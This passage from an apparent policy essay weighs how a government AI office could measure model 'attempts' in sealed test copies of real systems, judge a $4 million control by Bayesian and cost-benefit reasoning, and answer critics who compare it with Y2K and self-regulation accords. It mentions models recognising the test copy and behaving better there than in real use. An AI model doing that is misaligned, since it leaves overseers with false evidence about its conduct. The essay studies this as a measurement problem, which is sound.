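| Comparison | 10,000 runs against sealed copies of real systems, half of them, chosen at random, with a new control |
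| Result without the control | 15 attempts in 5,000 runs |
| Result with the control | 5 attempts in 5,000 runs |
| Cost of the control | $4 million a year |
| Spending rule | Reduce the control to spot checks if its estimated benefit stays below its cost for two quarters |
| Evaluation | Outside auditors report after 12 months, with money the office has already set aside |

Suppose the year passes without an incident costing over $10 million. The sceptic gave this a 98 per cent chance and the office 80 per cent, so the quiet year favours the sceptic by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who had trusted both equally would now give the sceptic a 55 per cent chance of being right. Settling the matter this way would take many quiet years.

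The small incidents are far more informative. In 5,000 runs without the control, the office expected 20 attempts and the sceptic expected 5. If attempts are independent of each other, the 15 that occurred favour the office by a factor of

(20 / 5)¹⁵ × e^−(20 − 5) ≈ 330.

The sceptic was almost certainly wrong about how often models make such attempts, but may still be right that the attempts rarely do much damage. An office that records only disasters has almost nothing to learn from until one happens.

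The same record helps in deciding whether the control is worth its cost. In the test, the control cut attempts from 3 to 1 per 1,000 runs. If developers carry out a million runs a year on real systems, it would prevent about 2,000 attempts at a cost of $2,000 each, so it pays for itself if the average attempt would do more than $2,000 of harm. Because the test recorded so few attempts, the number prevented could be anywhere from about 250 to 3,750, and the harm per attempt needed to break even could be anywhere from about $16,000 down to $1,100. A larger test would narrow these ranges.

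Now suppose that the average harm in the log of real incidents is $500. The control then saves about $1 million a year in ordinary incidents, which on its own seems too little to justify keeping it under the spending rule. If the control also lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident by three percentage points, that is worth another $3 million a year, and the total of $4 million just covers its cost. No test of this size can measure a three-point reduction, so that part of the estimate rests on judgement. The record shows which part of the benefit was measured and which was judged, a distinction nobody could make for the $100 billion that Americans spent on Y2K.

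A model may recognise the sealed copy and behave better there than it would outside, a weakness that clock tests did not have. The office can partly check this by comparing the rate of attempts in the copies with the rate in the log of real incidents. If real attempts are much more common, the copies are misleading. Finding no such gap is only partly reassuring, because the log omits attempts that nobody noticed.

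### Two objections to having such an office

An office that exists to reduce a risk has an interest in the risk being large. Its staff will probably be people who already worry about that risk, and its budget depends on others worrying too. The Council was partly protected from this because it had little money of its own and a closing date. A permanent AI office would have neither protection. Public forecasts and an official sceptic would make exaggeration easier to catch, but the office could still inflate its importance by counting trivial incidents as near misses. An outside body, such as GAO in the United States, should therefore check the office's definitions as well as its totals.

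Other critics fear the opposite, that an office will take the place of rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By its terms, the June order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of models, and the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. A government asked why it has not regulated can point to a task force, an accord and a table of dates.

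Defenders of the arrangement can cite Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, who argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation sometimes works but requires the involvement of others, including the government. The Accord may also be a first step. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

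Y2K supports the critics more than it first appears to. The Council had no power to regulate anyone, but regulators took part in it, and the sectors with inspectors produced the most trustworthy figures. The companies that signed the Accord don't seem to face any federal inspector with comparable powers, so the Force has less to coordinate. If a company misses the 31 December date, the Force can complain in public, but it is unclear what else it can do.
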